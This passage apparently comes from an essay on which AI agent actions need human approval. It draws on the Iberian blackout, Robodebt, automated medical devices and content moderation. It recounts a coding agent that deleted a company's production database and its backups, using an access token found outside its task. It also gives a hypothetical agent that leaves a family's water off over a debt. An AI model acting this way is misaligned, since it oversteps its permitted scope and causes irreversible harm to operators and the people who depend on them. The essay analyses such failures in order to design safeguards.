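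The reason for closing a valve can also expire. Suppose engineers mend the pipe at Mill Lane by noon on Tuesday, but the agent notices that the family owes £340 and leaves the valve closed. The permission system doesn't check this decision because it involves no new tool call. The family is without water because of the debt, and the company is in breach of its duty to finish promptly and arguably guilty of the offence as well. Requiring prior approval wouldn't prevent this, but a valve that reopens automatically when the repair ends would.

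### Cutting off homes to save the grid

European power grids run at 50 hertz (Hz), meaning the current completes 50 cycles a second. The frequency stays there as long as power stations supply as much electricity as customers use. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency drops. Spanish generators must keep running down to 47.5 Hz, but below that they may disconnect to avoid damage. These disconnections deepen the shortage, and more generators disconnect until the whole grid loses power.

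Automatic load shedding is meant to stop this. Relays, which are automatic switches, measure the frequency and disconnect customers in blocks as it falls past fixed thresholds, until demand matches what the remaining generators can supply. Nobody approves each disconnection. The relays are far simpler than an AI system, but an AI agent that did their job would come under the people/things rule. (The EU's AI Act lists safety components in electricity supply among its high-risk uses.)

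Spain's relays went through all their steps on 28 April 2025, in the first seconds of a blackout that covered mainland Spain and Portugal. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official European investigation, about 2,000 megawatts (MW) of generation in Spain disconnected in three waves between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17. The frequency then began to fall. The Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025) gives these times for the load shedding:

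| Time | Frequency | Load due to disconnect |
|---|---|---|
| 12:33:20.24 | 49.48 Hz | First group of pumping stations |
| 12:33:20.50 | 49.30 Hz | Second group of pumping stations |
| 12:33:20.76 | 48.80 Hz | Second block of customers |
| 12:33:21.00 | 48.60 Hz | Third block of customers |
| 12:33:21.82 | 48.20 Hz | Fifth block of customers |
| 12:33:22.04 | 48.00 Hz | Sixth and last block of customers |

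The whole sequence took 1.8 seconds, too little time for a human to decide anything, let alone consider which households had someone on a ventilator.

The scheme disconnects pumping stations first, because they push water uphill to store energy and nobody loses power if they stop for an hour. It disconnects customers only once the frequency has fallen to 49 Hz. The scheme therefore acts on things before people, but it does not prohibit actions that affect people.

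The Government of Spain puts the pumping load that disconnected at 2,037 MW. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), a report by the grid operator Red Eléctrica, gives about 2,000 MW for the first step and another 588 MW for the second. Both sources put the large customers connected directly to the high-voltage grid at about 1,400 MW. That figure excludes households, which get their power from local networks.

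The load shedding didn't work. It is designed for a shortage of power, but ENTSO-E found that generators disconnected in this blackout because the voltage was too high, the first blackout of that kind in Europe. Each disconnection removed equipment that had been holding the voltage down and left the power lines carrying less power. Lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, so the Government of Spain thinks the shedding probably made the overvoltage worse. Red Eléctrica reports that the Spanish system collapsed at 12:33:24. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW, all the electricity they were using, and that restoring it took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

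The relays may have done harm by cutting people off, but that is a poor argument for putting a human in charge of them. Nobody could have diagnosed a new kind of blackout in two seconds, and when a power station fails, which is the ordinary case, waiting for approval could bring down the whole grid. Leaving the customers connected probably wouldn't have saved the system. According to the government's report, the voltage in places was still more than 20% above normal even after the last block, so generators would have kept disconnecting anyway.

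Human control may have contributed to the blackout at an earlier stage. Shunt reactors lower the voltage when operators connect them to the grid. In Spain operators switch them by hand, and they had disconnected some earlier that day when the voltage was too low. ENTSO-E found that at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and that operators couldn't add the rest in time because manual switching is slow. This was one cause among several, so automatic reactors might not have prevented the blackout. The case is still good evidence for the permissive half of the rule, because switching a reactor is clearly an action on a thing, keeping a human in charge of it protected nobody's rights, and the delay may have helped to leave two countries without power.

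The target test works well for both devices because it allows software to switch reactors and open circuit breakers. The effect test can allow the reactors if remote consequences don't count, but the relays are harder to fit because their purpose is to disconnect homes. Human judgement comes in earlier, when engineers choose the thresholds and the order in which customers lose power.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

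PocketOS is a small company whose software runs the daily business of rental firms, mostly car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers rely on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in a post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

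The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway's tokens weren't limited to one purpose, so it also worked for deleting data. The agent sent a single request, Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation, and nine seconds later the volume was gone. The backups were deleted too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The latest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old.

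The harm reached people through several steps. PocketOS lost its data, so the rental firms lost every booking and new customer record from the past three months. On Saturday morning people came to collect their cars, and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer firms were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them. The outcome was better than Crane had feared. PocketOS had its data back by 30 April, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

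The target test would have permitted the action, since the agent was deleting storage and apparently believed it held only test data. The people who turned up for their cars had never heard of PocketOS, and nothing in the request indicated that the deletion would affect them.

Preventing this didn't require a rule about people. Claude Code's auto mode is designed to block the deletion of a database that the user hasn't named, regardless of who depends on it. Crane asks for similar safeguards: a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, tokens that work for only one kind of operation, and backups stored somewhere else. These would also protect a database that mattered only to its owner. For deletions, a check on destructive commands therefore protects even people better than the people/things rule does.

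When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted a rule against destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user requests them. Crane confirms that the quoted wording is consistent with the agent's written instructions, though an explanation that a model writes afterwards is weak evidence of why it acted. The rule didn't literally cover deleting a storage volume, the worst thing the agent could do, because that isn't a git command.

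### When the entry is the right

The people at the rental counter still had a right to their cars. They had lost the firm's evidence of that right, which anyone with a confirmation email could replace. Some records matter more, because changing the entry changes the right itself.

Land is the clearest example. In England and Wales, the buyer of a registered house becomes its legal owner only when the Land Registry enters the buyer's name. If the registry enters the wrong person, that person is the legal owner until someone corrects the register. The rightful owner therefore loses the house the moment the entry changes, with no chain of events in between to examine, as there is when an agent closes a valve and the family later suffers from the lack of water.

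Other records control whether people can use a right they already have. If a benefits office wrongly lists a pensioner as dead, she is still entitled to her pension, but the payments stop and her bank may freeze her account. Governments can also do this deliberately. In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration entered more than 6,000 living immigrants in its death records. The action directly changed only data, but it cut those people off from benefits, bank accounts and legal work.

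This is a serious problem for any version of the rule that counts data as things. The mistake is the initial decision to call the entry a thing, so looking further along the chain of consequences can't fix it. But it may be easier to fix than the problem with valves. An organisation usually knows which of its fields hold a title, a licence, a balance or a person's status, and there aren't many of them. It can treat any change to those fields as an action on a person, and leave the agent free to correct spelling and reformat postcodes.

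### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm a government can do by writing numbers into records. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. APRA, Australia's financial regulator, explains in its overview of the official inquiry, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), that the Department of Human Services looked for overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on income averaging.

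People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depended on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office had figures for the whole year. The scheme compared the two, and if they seemed not to match, the person was asked to explain. If the person didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be five years old, the program divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

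Suppose a student, Mei, works full time from July to December and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She then studies from January to June, earns nothing, correctly reports that she earned nothing, and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, suppose that claimants can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing anything and that each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. Mei's income for the year is A$26,000, so the average is A$1,000 a fortnight:

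| | What happened | What the program assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit received | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Every figure in the calculation was correct, and neither Mei nor the tax office made a mistake, but she now has a debt of A$5,850 on her record. Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned the same amount all year, but people with steady full-time jobs seldom claim these benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, made this point in The Conversation and added that students were especially exposed because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

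Mortgage Business puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The paper also reports that victims told the inquiry they were afraid when notices arrived and debt collectors contacted them. Mothers testified about children who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

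The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019, and the Federal Court ruled against the scheme the same month. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, counting refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

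The Royal Commission, an inquiry with strong legal powers, heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese's statement on the findings, quotes the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, calling Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes described averaging without other evidence as "patently unreliable" and said it was startling how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. Officials had ignored questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

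An AI agent could run such a scheme using only actions on data. It would match two databases, divide a number by 26 and write the result in a field. The entries didn't create a legal debt, so Mei owed nothing, whatever her record showed. But the government sent letters, used debt collectors and withheld tax refunds on the basis of these records, and hundreds of thousands of people paid. An entry with no legal force can therefore have most of the effects that a change in someone's rights would have.

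Requiring a human to approve each debt would have helped only if that person had to see Mei's payslips. An official with just the annual figure and the averaging rule would have done the same division and signed the result. Appeals, too, fix a system only if someone with authority over all of it acts on the rulings. Community Legal Centres Australia points out that a tribunal struck down averaging in numerous individual cases while the scheme carried on.

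The deeper fault was that the department put the burden of proof on the person. It raised a debt unless they could disprove it, so missing payslips hurt them. If the department had been required to prove what someone earned in each fortnight, it could not have claimed anything when payslips were missing.

### Meter readings and merged accounts

Deleting old meter readings, action (e), looks more dangerous in light of Robodebt, because it can recreate the same conditions without anyone touching a customer's account. Suppose Amina moves into a flat on 1 July. The flat uses 240 cubic metres of water that year, 180 of them before she arrived, because the previous tenant had a leaking toilet. With monthly readings, the company can see that she used 60. If the agent has deleted those readings and kept only the annual total, the company might spread the total evenly over the year and charge her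 for half of it, 120 cubic metres. At £2 a cubic metre, she would pay £240 instead of £120.

Whether the deletion harms Amina depends on who has the burden of proof over her bill. If the company can't charge for water it can't show she used, it bears the loss when readings are missing, and it could let the agent delete old readings without approval. If she has to disprove the bill, the agent is deleting evidence she needs. Customers who want a refund usually have to prove something in either case, so the company still needs to keep readings for a reasonable period. But putting the burden of proof on the company would help most customers more than having a clerk approve each deletion.

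Merging two customer records, action (f), can create a debt directly. If the father owes £340 and the son owes nothing, the merged account shows the son owing £340. The son doesn't legally owe it, but neither did Mei owe anything. The merge might also drop information. Suppose the father's record notes that he is on home dialysis, which entitles him to bottled water during a long interruption. If the merged record keeps only the son's details, nobody would notice that the note was missing until the next burst.

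Besides comparing dates of birth, the permission system could therefore check whether the merge would change anything that affects either record's holder, such as the balance, account status or medical notes. If these are the same in both records, even a mistaken merge does little immediate harm. If the merge would add a debt to a record that had none, or remove a medical note, a member of staff should review it. The software can make this check without predicting anything, because it already has both records.

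### How far to follow the consequences

Unless it excludes unlikely and remote effects, the effect test covers even restarting the telemetry server (a), the action that looked safest. A pipe might burst during the few minutes without sensor data and flood a cellar that an alarm would have saved. Leaving the faulty server running could affect people too. If every option affects somebody, the test requires a human to approve every action and no longer distinguishes between them. The earlier agreement that the agent could restart the server on its own depended on ignoring such effects.

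One possible limit is to count an effect only if nothing else has to happen between the agent's action and the harm. This limit is easy to avoid, because whoever designs a process can add steps to it. It exempts the telemetry server, since a flood would also need a burst, but it could have exempted Robodebt too. The department might have argued that the averaging only prompted a letter, that the debt followed from Mei's failure to answer it, and that a debt collector pursued the debt. SCHUFA defended its credit scores similarly, by saying that the lender makes the decision.

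Foreseeability looks better, and courts already use it to decide who is liable for an accident. Its weakness is that the answer depends on whose foresight counts. The agent at PocketOS apparently expected to delete test data, which would have affected nobody. A careful engineer would have checked what the volume contained and found in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. The limit therefore has to depend on what a competent person would discover before acting, not on what the agent believes. An agent that hasn't checked has to stop, and a permission system should treat any call marked "unknown" the same way.

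A third approach would count only identifiable victims, people whom someone could name beforehand. This fits the idea that people deserve a hearing, because only a known person can be heard. But it would make the agent stop needlessly before closing the street valve in action (c). The company can list all sixty households from its network map, yet hardly anything they could say would be a reason to let the burst continue. The approach would also allow some much worse actions, such as halving the dose of chlorine that keeps the water safe. A few people may fall ill as a result, and they matter just as much even though nobody can name them in advance.

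The last candidate is the size of the effect, which the GDPR's "similarly significant" threshold uses. English water law also uses it, in forms that are easy to automate. A company needn't give notice of an immaterial reduction in supply, and it must provide another supply within 24 hours, a limit that can be enforced with a clock. Load shedding is harder. A per-person threshold would let the relays act, since an hour without power is a nuisance in most homes, but a threshold for total harm would not, since the relays may cut off a whole city. Even the per-person threshold fails if one household has a patient on a ventilator.

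The four limits give these results:

| Action | Directness | Foreseeability | Identifiable victims | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Restart the telemetry server | Agent alone | Agent alone | Agent alone | Agent alone |
| (c) Close a street valve for a burst | Human | Human | Human | Depends how long it lasts |
| (d) Close a household's valve for debt | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Shed load on a failing grid | Human | Human | Human, if the operator can list the homes | Human, if the total counts |
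| Delete the PocketOS volume | Agent alone | Human, by a careful engineer's standard | Human, if someone reads the data first | Human, if a lost booking is serious enough |
| Record a Robodebt debt | Human, if the entry itself counts | Human | Human | Human |

The effect test can be made workable, since any of the four criteria would exempt the telemetry server. Combining foreseeability with size works best in the other cases, because it restricts the PocketOS deletion and the Robodebt debts but exempts short, minor interruptions. The test should leave out directness.

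None of them handles load shedding well. The effect on customers is immediate, predictable and, in total, very large. A threshold for each person would let the relays act automatically, but for a bad reason, because it treats the loss of power as too small to matter. Anyone who wants to keep load shedding automatic has to defend it as an action on people. The justification is that the relays must act within a second or two, and that in most emergencies waiting for a human would leave far more people without power.

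## Actions on people that are automated for good reason

Like power-grid relays, some other automated systems act on people without anyone's approval. Implanted defibrillators shock patients' hearts, insurers' programs pay claims, and social networks' software removes millions of posts. Few people want a human to approve each of these actions first, but the reasons differ, and some are better than others.

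### Shocks, brakes and insulin

An implanted defibrillator monitors its owner's heartbeat and gives an electric shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. The shock affects a person very directly, but a human approver would usually be too late. Someone in cardiac arrest loses consciousness within seconds, and the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10% for every minute without resuscitation or a shock. In the MADIT-II trial, published in 2002, 1,232 patients with damaged hearts received either a defibrillator or conventional treatment alone. Over an average of 20 months, 14.2% of the defibrillator group died, compared with 19.8% of the conventional treatment group.

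Most defibrillators on the walls of stations and gyms leave the last step to a bystander. The device analyses the heart rhythm, determines whether a shock would help and, if so, tells the bystander to press a button. Few bystanders can read a heart trace, so their real job is to make sure that nobody is touching the patient, not to judge whether a shock is needed.

Automatic emergency braking works on a similar timescale. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) describes a study of 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, conducted by a partnership between car makers and the US road safety regulator. Cars with the system had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes, according to MITRE's *Partnering to advance traffic safety* (2025). The version that detects pedestrians cut frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by only 9%. The study was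 not randomised, so some of the difference may come from who drives the newer cars.

Too much insulin can kill, but automated pumps adjust the dose every few minutes using readings from a glucose sensor. A patient who had to approve each change would wake about a hundred times a night. In a six-month trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes, published in 2019, patients' time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with such a system. It stayed at 59% in the comparison group, who had sensors and pumps but adjusted the doses themselves.

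These devices are acceptable mainly because they benefit the person they act on, who would almost certainly agree if asked, and because trials or crash data show that they help. Speed alone wouldn't justify them, because a machine can also do harm quickly. A ride-hailing platform that suspends a driver reported as drunk has a weaker justification, since it acts against the driver to protect others. The emergency can justify blocking new trips for the few minutes until someone on the night shift reads the report, but not closing the account.

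People still decide a lot in advance. A later trial, MADIT-RIT, compared settings for implanted defibrillators in 1,500 patients. With conventional settings, 20% of patients received unnecessary treatment from the device. That fell to about 5% when the device waited longer before treating, up to a minute for moderately fast rhythms, and to 4% when it reacted only to very fast ones. By choosing those settings, doctors protected patients in a way that nobody could have by approving individual shocks.

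### Machines that may grant but not refuse

Waiving a late fee, action (h) at the water company, isn't urgent, but an agent could be allowed to do it because the customer gains and has nothing to contest. Under some laws, whether a human is needed depends on whether the decision favors the person affected.

Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, translated in activemind.legal's *§ 37 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, adds an exception to Article 22 of the GDPR for insurance. A program may decide a claim alone if it grants what the person asked for. The ordinary restrictions apply to refusals, except where binding rules fix the payment for medical treatment and so leave little to judge. In those cases the program may also refuse all or part of a claim, provided the person can then get a human to intervene.

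California's rule on health insurers, which followed the reports of doctors denying claims in batches, is stricter about refusals. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), AI may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. The list omits approvals, so insurers can plausibly automate those. The next sentence of the law reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional, which arguably covers approvals too. But it seems to cover only denials and modifications, because it refers back to a provision that only restricts who may deny or modify a request. When an insurer refuses care, it must also give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

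In insurance, it makes sense to automate approvals but not refusals. A program that approves too readily loses money for the insurer that chose it, but one that refuses too readily saves the insurer money and harms patients. Automating approvals also gives reviewers more time for the cases in which someone stands to lose.

Letting an AI agent grant requests but not refuse them works less well when there isn't enough for everyone. Suppose a water company sets aside £10,000 a year to waive late fees of £20. The agent grants the first 500 eligible requests, and the money runs out in March. A family that asks in April gets nothing, even though the agent never refused anyone. Council flats and university places have the same problem, since giving a place to one applicant takes it from another. Insurance mostly avoids this because an insurer owes every valid claim, however many others it has paid.

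Granting a person's request can also harm someone who made no request. If a motorist's insurer automatically pays the full claim of a stranger who says the motorist hit their car, the motorist may pay higher premiums for years.

Automated approvals can discriminate too, even if humans make every refusal. Suppose two groups of 100 customers ask for a waiver, and 90 in each group qualify. The agent recognises good cases less often in group B, perhaps because those customers write in a second language. Reviewers have got used to approving about half of whatever the agent passes to them:

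| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who qualify | 90 | 90 |
| Approved by the agent | 80 | 50 |
| Sent to a human | 20 | 50 |
| Approved by the human | 10 | 25 |
| Total approved | 90 | 75 |

At least fifteen customers in group B don't get a waiver they should have had. A careful reviewer would have approved 40 of the 50, but one who trusts the agent's sorting won't notice that the pile for group B contains better cases. Group B also waits longer, an average of two and a half days compared with one day for group A if a review takes five days.

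The company can still automate action (h), but it should compare outcomes between groups and avoid a fixed budget. A simple rule, such as waiving everyone's first late fee, would avoid the fixed budget. The agent should pass requests it can't grant to a human without adding its opinion.

### Online moderation and the right to complain

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms, allows a platform to remove a post or suspend an account automatically, but gives the user a right to complain to the platform. Article 20, reprinted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

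*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers 630 million moderation decisions that eight platforms reported to an EU database for the second half of 2025. TikTok had fully automated 91% of the decisions it reported. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review.

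The delay caused by human review is a better argument for this automation than the volume of decisions, which is the usual one. A fraudulent advertisement or a video of an assault does its damage while it waits for a reviewer, whereas a platform can usually restore a harmless post. Volume rules out careful human approval but not hurried approval, which is worth little. At 30 seconds per decision, about 9,000 people working five hours a day could have approved all 630 million. That is feasible, since Facebook alone has 15,000 moderators worldwide, according to Griffin and Stallman's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). At five minutes per decision, the platforms would need 90,000 people.

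Platforms reverse many of the moderation decisions that users appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculates a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, based on 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome. TikTok reversed 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%.

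People complain mostly when they think they have a case, so these rates don't mean that platforms get four decisions in ten wrong. In that half-year, TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions, equal to about 2.8% of the 259 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative under its terms. The comparison is rough because some complaints concern other kinds of decision, but the result is close to the 2.4% error rate implied by TikTok's claim that 97.6% of its automated removals were correct. Even a small error rate can mean seven million mistakes in six months, counting only those that somebody complained about.

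Griffin and Stallman think a human doesn't have to read each complaint, because the DSA's preamble makes complaint "systems" subject to human review. They would rather have a small, well-paid team study samples of decisions and correct the software than have exhausted moderators glance at everything. This is probably the better way to find systematic errors, but it is less convincing as a reading of the law, because Article 20 applies its ban on purely automated means to the decisions themselves. Sampling also doesn't help a user whose complaint isn't in the sample.

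Griffin and Stallman make an exception for people who lose a whole account, who they say should generally be able to reach a human. A small business can lose its customers along with its page. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* announced that on 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promises to improve the complaint process on Facebook and Instagram binding. Meta has four months to comply. Users will be able to explain their complaint in a text box and attach up to three files, for example to prove that a page is theirs. But Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, reports that unjustified account bans are a large problem and that Meta apparently also handles complaints automatically. One campaigner wants Meta to say who will examine the attachments.

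Outsiders can't easily check how much content moderation is automated. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their published reports but labelled no decisions in the EU database as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, although it claimed to have made them on the day the content appeared.

### People who prefer a machine

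Some people would choose an automated decision. Many airports let travellers either queue for an officer or use an electronic gate that compares their face with their passport. The gate can admit them, but if it finds no match, it sends them to the officer.

Surveys give mixed evidence of what people want when more is at stake. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 11,000 American adults and found that 71% opposed letting AI make the final decision in hiring, while 7% favoured it. Yet 47% thought AI would be better than humans at treating all applicants the same way, and 15% thought it would be worse. Evidently, some people expect AI to be more even-handed but still don't want it to decide. The survey took place weeks after ChatGPT came out, so opinions may have changed since.

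In experiments, people's opinions of automated decisions depend on the task. Min Kyung Lee reported in 2018 that people considered an algorithm as fair as a human manager at scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. Theo Araujo and colleagues got results more favourable to automation in 2020, when they gave 958 Dutch adults scenarios about health, justice and the media. Participants often rated automated decisions at least as highly as those of human experts, particularly when the decision was important.

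Evidence also supports the example of the welfare applicant who would rather not confess to an official. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, 239 people talked about their health with an on-screen interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid to disclose things than those who believed a person did. However, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who see an algorithm make mistakes tend to abandon it for a human forecaster, even after seeing it outperform the human. A preference for human deciders is therefore weak evidence that humans decide better, though it may still be a reason to offer a human decider.

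Since preferences differ this much, letting people waive a right to a human respects more of those preferences than requiring a human in every case. But the choice has to be real, and a long wait for the human can undermine it. If the program answers in four seconds and the human in six weeks, someone who needs a car for work will choose the program whatever they think of it. One person also can't choose for others, such as the rest of a household that shares a water account.

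### The cost of waiting

Holding an action for human review can harm the person affected while they wait. California's law recognises this by barring AI from delaying a patient's care as well as denying it. But human reviewers also cause delay, and the same section allows insurers up to five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey of 1,000 doctors, more than a quarter said that insurers' approval requirements had led to a serious adverse event for one of their patients. That figure may overstate the harm from review itself, because doctors dislike these requirements and paperwork causes part of the delay.

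The water company faces the same trade-off when it turns the water back on after repairs. Suppose the agent reopens the supply to 1,000 homes a year and gets two wrong, flooding a kitchen each time. A reviewer would catch one of the two mistakes but delay each reopening by three hours. Prior approval would prevent one flooded kitchen a year, but households would spend a total of 3,000 more hours without water. The company might reasonably decide either way, as long as it counts the wait as a harm.

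A permission system should therefore have a setting for what happens if nobody answers a request. Reopening a valve after a repair could go ahead after 20 minutes unless an engineer objects, but disconnecting the bakery for debt should never go ahead by default, because the bakery loses nothing while the company waits for its money.

### What is left of the rule

With these exceptions, the people/things rule restricts far fewer actions on people. A human should decide beforehand if an action takes or withholds something important from a particular person, waiting would do less harm than a mistake, and the person hasn't freely chosen to have a machine decide. Disconnecting the bakery, closing a courier's account and refusing medical treatment meet these conditions. So does allocating scarce places, because giving a place to one person means refusing it to another. A large number of actions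 doesn't justify an exception by itself, but it means that the list of actions requiring a human decision has to be short enough for careful review.

Supporters of a strict rule can answer that whoever runs the system will also interpret the exceptions. A company can describe nearly any action as urgent, as a benefit to customers or as something they agreed to in the terms of service. The number of cases is the most suspect excuse, because the organisation creates it. Australia's welfare department could have used that excuse for Robodebt, whereas requiring an official to examine each person's payslips would have made the scheme too expensive to run. On this view, the cost of human review is useful because it limits how many people an organisation can act against at once.

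This is a good argument against letting companies write their own exceptions, but not against having exceptions. Defibrillator manufacturers have to satisfy a regulator before they can sell a device, with evidence about that specific device used for a specific purpose. Legislators or regulators could also exempt other specific actions based on evidence, and keep prior approval as the default for serious decisions against people. An operator that wanted to automate disconnections would then have to persuade legislators or regulators, who don't profit from them.

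## Other criteria: reversibility, stakes and discretion

Instead of distinguishing between people and things, a rule for AI agents can depend on whether anyone can undo the action, how much harm a mistake would do, whether the law leaves a choice to make, or which area the system works in. Companies and governments already use all four criteria, and each would send a different set of the water company's actions to a human.

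### Reversibility

An action is reversible if someone can fully undo its effects in time and with acceptable effort and expense. A reversibility rule lets the agent take such actions alone and requires a human to approve the rest. Claude Code's auto mode works partly this way, since irreversibility is one of its grounds for blocking a tool call. Anthropic also considered reversibility when it graded the harm in past coding sessions. Its scale ran from 0 for a fully reversible action, such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10 for company-wide, irreversible harm, such as leaking all of a company's source code. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7.

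Even with an undo command, an action is reversible in practice only if a copy of the earlier state survives. At PocketOS it didn't, because the backups were in the volume that the agent deleted. Somebody also has to notice the mistake before other changes build on it. Suppose the water company's agent merges the father's and son's records on Monday. By Friday the son has paid £60 and the father has changed his phone number, so whoever splits the account has to work out which change belongs to which man.

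Companies can design their systems so that many actions are reversible. The water company could keep deleted readings for 30 days and store both original records after a merge. This is often better than having the AI ask for approval, because the company can also undo mistakes that a reviewer would have missed. It doesn't work for disclosures, because a stranger who has read a customer's medical notes will still know what they said.

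Reversibility is least reliable as a criterion for refusals, because correcting the record can still leave the person worse off. If an agent wrongly refuses a family a council flat, an official can correct the record three weeks later, but by then another family has moved in. Daniel, the borrower whose credit file contained his father's debt, may get his car loan only after losing the job he needed the car for.

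So "reversible" is ambiguous in much the same way as "affects a person". It can mean that the company can restore the valve or the record, or that it can undo the effects on the people who depended on them. Software can often check the first but usually not the second.

### Stakes: four levels in Canada

Canada's federal government decides where it needs a human mainly by how much is at stake. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets four impact levels, shown here as they stood in the 2023 text:

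| Level | Impact | Typical duration | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system may decide alone |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A human makes the final decision |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of proposed amendments, kept this division. It added that staff should be able to override the system at every level and that departments should record these overrides and use them to find faults.

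The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the questionnaire a department fills in to find a system's level. The 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points, and a system reaches Level III at 51% of them. Only 52 points depend on the system's impact on people and the environment, and another 8 on the type of decision. A system with the maximum for both could therefore have only 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. In practice such a system would probably get more points elsewhere, for example for using sensitive data, but the score measures how risky the project is as well as how the system could affect people.

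Safeguards can also lower the level. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, so a human must decide. If the department earns at least 80% of the separate points for safeguards, such as audit trails and consultations, the tool deducts 15% of the risk score. That leaves 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system may decide alone. The deduction is reasonable if the safeguards make mistakes less likely, but they don't make a mistake any less serious for the person concerned.

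The instructions for unknown answers are harder to defend. Under them, a department that doesn't know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. A cautious permission system instead holds a call when it can't determine who will be affected.

Canada uses other criteria besides stakes. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers only decisions that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. An agent that ran a department's heating would be outside the directive, even if the boiler was dangerous. The directive also excludes systems that apply a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, without judgement. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* calls for stronger oversight of systems that can act, and says departments should always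 consider whether the directive applies to these systems.

### Stakes: from two American categories to one

The US government tried something close to a people/things split and then dropped it. In March 2024, the White House budget office (OMB) issued a memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, that set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Its two categories of risky system were "rights-impacting" AI, which significantly affected matters such as civil rights, privacy or access to services, and "safety-impacting" AI, which significantly affected human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

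In April 2025 a new memo merged the two categories into "high-impact" AI. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, conclude that it covers largely the same systems, although the list of presumed cases lost election infrastructure and many uses in education. (Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo.) A new administration with different priorities kept most of the coverage without the distinction, which suggests that the two categories had little effect on which systems were judged to need care.

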